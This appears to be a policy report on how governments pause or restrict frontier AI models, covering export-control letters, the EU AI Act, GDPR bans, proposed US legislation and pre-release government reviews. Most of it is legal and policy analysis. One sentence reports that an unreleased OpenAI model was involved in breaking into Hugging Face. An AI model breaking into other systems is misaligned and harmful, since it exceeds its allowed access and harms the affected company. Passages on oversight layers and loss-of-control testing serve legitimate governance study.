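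According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a July hearing that BIS did not need formal agreement from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, to send a letter. He said that no interagency review had preceded the letter to Anthropic, denied that a phone call had prompted it, and said that BIS had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. When a congresswoman pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That is awkward for the government because, by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later thought highly of Fable 5's June safeguards.

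The June letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

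The act requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed that process, who decides whether to restore access, and on what criteria. Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce had not followed the process, although he maintained that a letter needs no interagency review.

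### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Even a properly issued letter can only require a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Lawyers disagree about whether letting a customer type questions into a hosted model counts as any of these. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might be trying to control: the model's parameters, its answers, or any use of it.

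The parameters fit the law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But customers of a hosted model never receive the parameters, so a control on the parameters alone would instead affect the developer's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needs to repair a fault.

The regulations less clearly cover the model's answers. If a model explains how to build or use a hacking tool that the regulations cover, the explanation might itself be "technology", and the user has plainly received it. The Harvard Law Review essay raises two difficulties with this theory. First, Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention their answers or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Second, BIS has said that potential access to information does not amount to releasing it, so an answer that nobody has asked for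 yet would not count as released.

Most customers lost ordinary use of the model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies widely rely on these opinions, and BIS still keeps them on its website.

Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as well as exports. The bill responds to Chinese firms that rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In late November, Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* still described it as passed only by the House. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove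 doubt about a power an agency already has, so the vote is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions.

The government has a case. Loveless argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Officials could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities this way without access to its parameters, and Anthropic itself has often warned about this.

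The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. An expert can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the regulations don't treat handing over object code as a deemed export. It's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model an export. The comparison is less convincing when the customer is a laboratory copying a model on a large scale, and a letter confined to such customers would have been easier to defend.

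Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, finds it ironic that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them once they are public. A foreign user can therefore download a complete copy of an open-weight model without a licence, while the June letter required one for asking Fable 5 a question.

On these arguments, the order stood on firm ground for foreign engineers who handled the parameters and on weak ground for customers.

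### Why a doubtful power still works

A developer cannot wait for a court ruling before it complies, because it could face criminal penalties if the order proves lawful. Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but a customer did. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act and other laws. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a court to vacate.

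Decisions made under the 2018 act are difficult to challenge in court because the act exempts them from the statute that people normally use to contest federal agency actions. A challenger has to argue that officials went beyond their powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) concludes that negotiation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. That is probably right for a single company, but a developer that settles leaves the legal question open, and officials can then use the same threat against the next developer. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary review of new models.

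Courts have been less deferential about another measure, the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. In August a federal judge found them "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The actions began in February and concerned the government's own use of Claude, so they did not affect public access. The judge had temporarily blocked them earlier in the case. For a developer facing an export control letter, a similar block would matter more than the final ruling, because it could restore access while the case went on.

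The administration could try other laws, but they have gaps too. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most US sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

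### Withdrawal under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a power written specifically for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 93 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 93*), the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, so a withdrawal under Article 93 would be an ordered suspension, despite the word "request". For a company whose sales ran at Anthropic's third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

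The article lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, but it allows the Commission to demand a withdrawal, the harsher step, whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before demanding a withdrawal, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate and the developer would very likely go to court.

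The Commission can gather evidence before it orders a withdrawal. Its powers build on each other, according to an analysis by Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, summarised in the EU AI Act Newsletter. The Commission's AI Office can demand technical documents and reports under Article 91, and can commission independent evaluations under Article 92, with API access to the model. In guidance published by the European Commission, the office describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. Article 93 also provides for a more formal dialogue, in which a provider can offer commitments to reduce risk and the Commission can make them binding. These steps suggest weeks or months of discussion before a withdrawal, but the Act does not make the formal dialogue compulsory, so the Commission could move faster in an emergency.

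The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted that summer, does not seem to have changed the power to order withdrawal. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (August 2026) still lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the AI Office's options in serious cases.

Anthropic would have found a European withdrawal easier to carry out than the June order. Developers know roughly where their customers are from billing addresses and internet connections, and OpenAI had already blocked all of Italy. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that a commercial virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, defeats location checks. A European withdrawal would therefore remove the model from law-abiding European businesses more reliably than from an attacker.

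### Bans on processing personal data

European data protection authorities can stop a model without showing that it is dangerous. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets each national authority impose a temporary or permanent ban on processing personal data, meaning almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people. The authority has to find a breach of data protection law, such as a developer lacking a legal basis for training on people's posts or failing to correct false statements its model makes about them.

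A ban on processing personal data can lead a developer to withdraw a model, even though the regulation does not mention withdrawal. The developer cannot tell in advance which prompts will contain someone's name or medical history, so the simplest way to comply is to block access from the whole country.

If a company has its main European base in one country, that country's data protection authority normally leads on cross-border cases. Another country's authority can still act urgently on its own territory, for up to three months. A developer with no base in the EU has no lead authority and may have to deal with each country separately. A developer can challenge a ban in the national courts, but if it ignores one, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is more than the maximum fine under the AI Act.

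### What the American states can do

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The deadline for most reports is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that only the Illinois law requires third-party audits. The states enforce these duties mainly with fines, and none of the three laws appears to let an official suspend a model.

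Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports that reading. His company backed all three laws, and he describes them as transparency legislation and says Congress should now go further and create a power to block models. He would have less reason to ask for that power if the states already had it. The incident reports could still lead to a pause, because an official who learns of a serious incident within three days can ask the developer to withdraw the model.

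### Whether Congress should create a power to block models

Anthropic published its own proposal for such a power two days before the June order. Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people when badly designed or operated. He wants a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft.

Under Amodei's proposal, a developer would have to submit a powerful model for testing by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. If they showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism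 and arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would limit the scheme to developers that train models using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a release. If an evaluation went badly, officials who wanted to stop the model would still have to persuade the developer or find another legal power to use.

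A bill in Congress comes closer to Anthropic's position. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would also cover a model's development and its use inside the company, so the secretary could order a pause in training as well as a withdrawal.

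The main argument for a statute is that informal pressure avoids due process. Officials who only make a request don't have to record a finding, and a developer that agrees has no decision to appeal. HSF Kramer doubts that a review is voluntary when officials can impose export controls on a company that declines to take part. R Street calls the June order a mandatory clearance regime with less process than the voluntary one, and warns that any future administration could use the same tool against any company it found inconvenient. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

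Officials who prefer discretion can answer that it lets them act fast and reverse course easily. Lutnick imposed the June controls in a day and lifted them in under three weeks, whereas Congress, as Amodei himself complains, can take years to act. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But a statute can let officials act quickly without secrecy by allowing a provisional order that they must justify soon afterwards.

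The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. Under the Act, Lutnick would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and Amazon's report alone would hardly have supported that finding. But he could have issued a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The protection for developers would therefore depend heavily on how long such an order could last and how soon a court could review it.

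Opponents of any blocking power worry about delay. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits, and that rules can discourage innovation. In the same essay he complains that new drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulation, and fears that AI will produce more of them than the system can handle. A critic could ask why an AI regulator would be any faster. Developers replace their models every few months, so a seven-year review would be absurd, and even a review of several months could leave a model outdated on release. Delays would also hurt defenders, as they did in June.

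The other common objection is that regulation favours large incumbents, which can afford testers and lawyers more easily than new competitors. Anthropic's thresholds largely answer this for now, since a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would face no new duties. But a small company might train a dangerous model cheaply. In its framework, Anthropic recognises that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Such a threshold could cover small developers, which would make the objection much stronger.

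Delay seems the more serious of the two problems. A narrow power to stop a model in an emergency would cause much less delay than requiring approval before every release, and it would still have given both sides a procedure to follow on 12 June.

Support for this kind of power has grown since the summer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now also asks for legislation to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

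The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month, Trahan was rewriting the bill and considering going ahead without him. One dispute is over state law. The original bill would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, while Trahan's version would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but with 56 seats in the Senate and about 259 in the House, they will fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

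## Launches limited at the US government's request

Congress is debating a power to block models, but the executive branch has mostly relied on requests. It asks developers to submit their most capable models for testing before launch, and in June 2026 it asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 from the general public. The rules for these requests come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, and from a framework that the White House finished in August but did not publish.

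### The executive order of 2 June

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is mostly about defending government computers against hackers. Section 3 concerns "covered frontier models", models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold in classified tests. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the tests and set the threshold. The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

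The law firm Ropes & Gray finds it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer may not know in advance whether its model counts, and a foreign developer may hesitate to submit its model to an American signals intelligence agency.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests borrowing a solution from export control. For decades the government has published thresholds for controlled goods, such as bit lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A public threshold for AI would let developers plan their launches, but it would be harder to write because a model's hacking ability isn't something you can look up on a specification sheet.

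Accounts of the order differ on what the 30-day window precedes. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes it as a period before public release. Under the order, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Latham & Watkins points out the difference in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government could therefore have access to a model for 30 days, followed by a period of access for trusted partners before public release, and the order doesn't limit how long that period lasts.

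Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order has no criteria for choosing one bank or software company over another. Ropes & Gray warns that this could create a tiered market in which some companies get the best models before their competitors.

The government originally wanted more time with each model. The abandoned draft of the order allowed it up to 90 days, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would hurt American competitiveness.

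Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without statutory authority. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the export controls on Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer.

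Read literally, the disclaimer does not conflict with Lutnick's use of the 2018 export control law. It means only that section 3 creates no licensing power, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including that one. A developer would have been wrong to take the disclaimer as a promise that the government would not block its model.

### The GPT-5.6 launch hold

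OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in late June, more than a month before the framework was due. The series had three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, a mid-priced model; and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch.

Two White House offices, one led by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start by offering the new models only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

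OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 20 partners had access. The preview covered all three models, so customers also had to wait for the cheap ones. OpenAI's own tests had shown strong gains in hacking ability across the series.

Accounts of how customers gained access differ. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI put it more mildly in public, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied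 names, the government gave feedback, and the company expected the list to grow the following week. These accounts could all describe the same procedure if officials could reject a name.

Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to grade its models, OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the top grade for hacking ability. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

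On one hacking benchmark, however, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, and produced only about a third as much text. An official had already named Mythos as the threshold for a national security threat, so GPT-5.6 was an obvious model to hold back.

OpenAI said it had agreed because a short delay was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and because it wanted to help officials design a repeatable process for later models. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, since that would keep the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. In a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers."

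OpenAI's announcement also describes the phased release as a precaution, saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. Caution was probably not the main reason. In another post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Some of this time went into testing by human experts, which OpenAI had planned to continue for about two more weeks before the general launch. It is unclear what officials needed to see before they agreed. De Mooy observes that the process had no published criteria or defined timelines, so an outsider cannot tell whether the models passed a test or officials became more comfortable with them.

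The hold also divided the president's allies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The executive order required a framework by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said it had been ready on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from these and other companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went through the framework with officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

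The White House said it did not plan to publish the document. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know of the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites sources briefed on the August meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It could therefore apply to more models than the executive order, which was about hacking. For example, it might cover a model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at designing pathogens.

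Several officials from different parts of the administration carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release. This makes the test more relevant to the product customers will get, but a developer that learns of a serious fault a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the review could hinder a company's research as well as delay its launch, because AI companies use their unreleased models in that research. Limiting staff access would also address a real danger, since an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in breaking into another company, Hugging Face, in July. But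 the rule might instead apply to government employees, because the executive order calls for protection against insider risks while officials have access to a model.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although a review before release would be most valuable for them because developers cannot recall them afterward. The exclusion also covers Chinese companies' open models, which worry US officials most. Officials may have concluded that those companies would not take part anyway. American developers of open models are unhappy with the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

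In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration has a reasonable case for hiding the tests, because they could show an adversary what American agencies can detect. That is a weaker reason for hiding who qualifies, how a company asks for a review, or what happens when the 30 days end. The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework.

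### Reviews of later models

The review of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best documented since the framework was finished. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He also called it productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Neither account gives the length of the review beyond the general limit of 30 days.

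Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September, OpenAI released it to business users in Daybreak, a programme for approved testers, and announced a version with more safeguards for paying ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' report on the launch, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*, does not mention any list of government-approved customers.

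A model that OpenAI considered more dangerous than GPT-5.6 seems to have launched with less visible government control. The most likely explanation is that officials could raise their concerns before OpenAI announced a launch. OpenAI had also strengthened the safeguards after pausing some of its work on the model in August. Altman said the release had taken longer than hoped, but that pause could explain the delay just as well as the government's review.

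Google said on 21 July, before the framework was ready, that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 probably went through some form of review too, since Google DeepMind had already agreed to submit new models to CAISI and Anthropic had promised early access as part of the settlement that brought Fable 5 back. While the framework stays secret, outsiders mostly depend on developers or officials to disclose reviews, and could easily miss one that ended in an unannounced change to a model.

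### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page agreement on what developers should do inside their own companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

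The accord has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* goes through in turn:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
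- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

None of these layers, as the two newspapers describe them, specifies who can stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it could insist on fixing a fault before launch. But a company could also satisfy the accord by releasing a model and fixing it afterwards. The auditor assesses the controls but has no stated power to delay a release, and the government has no role in any layer. The signatories can choose their own auditors and have not committed to a common testing method.

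Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It is not legally enforceable, although it allows for its measures to become law later. For now, it could make pauses somewhat more likely by creating a way for bad news to reach the board.

### Whether the reviews are voluntary

OpenAI presents its handling of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's suspension. This is legally accurate, because the executive order sets no penalty for launching without a review and no order required OpenAI to limit its customers.

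Critics answer that a request is less voluntary once officials have shown what they may do after a refusal. The Center for American Progress calls the controls on Anthropic an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

OpenAI could learn from Anthropic's example. When OpenAI's preview opened, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks because Anthropic had declined a similar request. OpenAI was being offered a short delay during which some customers could still use its model. Kessler nearly made the connection explicit in a remark to Congress about BIS's "tools".

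The Center for American Progress opposes the administration on much else, but people with very different politics agree with the Center here. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally favours light regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument and treats the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

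The threat of export controls does not fully explain why developers accept voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing in 2024, long before anyone had used export controls on a model, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also made such agreements before Trump signed the executive order. On the day he signed it, OpenAI published a plan that called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. The Decoder suspects that business interests played a part, because large companies can bear the cost of reviews more easily than small ones. Even so, OpenAI is probably not accepting voluntary tests out of fear, since it is calling for mandatory ones.

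OpenAI wanted an open launch and publicly objected to the government's involvement in choosing customers, but it complied. Letting officials test a model can therefore fairly be called voluntary, but the word is misleading when applied to letting them decide who may buy it.

Informal control over which customers get access also creates opportunities for favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, secretly approves early access to a new model for its own party's national committee but not for the opposing party's. It offers no evidence that anyone has tried this. But if the selection criteria and the list both stay secret, a company or party that officials leave out may not learn that it has grounds to complain.

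Trump's AI framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a source familiar with the discussions told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The source added that China "doesn't care about that".

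## Pauses during reviews by privacy and online safety regulators

Privacy regulators began pausing AI products three years before the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. They were worried about what a service did with people's data rather than what an attacker could do with the model. In early 2026, several governments also acted over sexualised pictures made by Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI. Each pause covered a single country, region or feature, and the company often did either more or less than officials had required.

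| Case | What officials did | What the company did | Existing users | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Ordered a halt to processing the data of people in Italy | Blocked the whole country | Lost access | Four weeks |
| Meta AI in the EU, 2024–25 | Asked for a delay in training on Europeans' posts | Delayed the training and held back the assistant too | There were none yet | Over eleven months for the training, somewhat less for the assistant |
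| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Recommended a temporary suspension | Stopped new downloads | Kept access | Ten weeks |
| Grok's pictures, 2026 | Blocked Grok in some countries, investigated it in others | Limited who could make pictures, then which pictures | Kept the chatbot, except where governments blocked it | Two or three weeks for the main blocks |

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the fault from the press and opened an inquiry, which soon widened. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later fined OpenAI, set out four concerns beyond the leak: OpenAI had not properly told people that it was using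 their data, it seemed to have no legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and nothing kept out children under 13, although the service was not meant for them.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report on what it had done. OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, including paying customers. Business Standard's *Microsoft-owned OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT for users in Italy* quotes OpenAI's letter to them, which promised refunds and said the company had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante". The order was binding, however. The Garante banned the data processing and OpenAI chose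 to block access, but the company had no practical way to comply otherwise, so the suspension was effectively ordered.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority published its terms. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine conditions, and the ban would lapse once OpenAI had met the first seven, for which it had until 30 April:

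- Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models.
- Let people object to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from others, even if they had never used ChatGPT.
- Let people have false statements about them corrected or, where that was technically impossible, have the data erased.
- Show users the notice before they registered or returned.
- Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
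- Let users object to training on their own conversations, if it chose legitimate interest.
- Ask every user in Italy for their age.

The other two requirements were due after the service could return. OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

OpenAI knew what it had to do, by when, and who would check, whereas Anthropic received nothing this clear in June 2026. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April 2023, two days before the deadline (Fortune, 2023) and 29 days after the order.

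The changes were mostly notices and forms. OpenAI asked new users for a date of birth but did not verify it. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and offered an email address and a form. It did not have to retrain or withdraw a model. Some of the changes applied beyond Italy. The Garante, in a statement quoted by ANSA (2023), mentioned new information for users across Europe and in some cases outside it.

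The inquiry continued after the service came back. For the publicity campaign, OpenAI gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without first agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected, asked for a new plan, and found that one inadequate too. By then ChatGPT was running again, so the regulator had given up its best means of pressure. It had reserved the right to act again, but eventually imposed a fine.

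In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2023. Of this, €9 million was for the failings over legal basis, transparency and age checks, €5.68 million was for those over the campaign, and €320,000 was for not reporting the March leak to the Garante. The authority also ordered a new six-month campaign.

On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's entire decision. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's base in the EU in February 2024, before the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, even though it had properly opened the proceedings a month earlier. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) says the ruling overturned the substance of the decision, but the judge decided only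 which authority was competent, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. The ruling did not affect the emergency ban of 2023, because the case concerned only the fine and the new campaign.

### Meta AI in the European Union

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023. In March 2024 it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its models on the public posts of adult Europeans. The DPC raised concerns, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan.

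The Data Protection Commission (DPC) and Meta described the pause differently. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", while Meta's own account, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), said the company was disappointed by the DPC's request to delay. The British regulator, the ICO, was more open about its part, saying in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that Meta had "responded to our request to pause and review" the plans. None of these documents mentions a binding order, so Meta paused at the regulators' request.

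The request was about training data, but Meta also held back the assistant in Europe. Fratta wrote that without local data, Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". That may have been a real product judgement, but it also made the regulators look responsible for a delay they had not asked for.

Meta's later actions count against the explanation. The company launched the assistant across the EU in spring 2025 (in April, according to Euronews (2025)), before it had the data it had called essential. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) dates the planned start of training on Europeans' posts to 27 May. Meta's models had improved by the time of the launch, which could explain the change of mind, but the company evidently could have launched in 2024 and chose not to.

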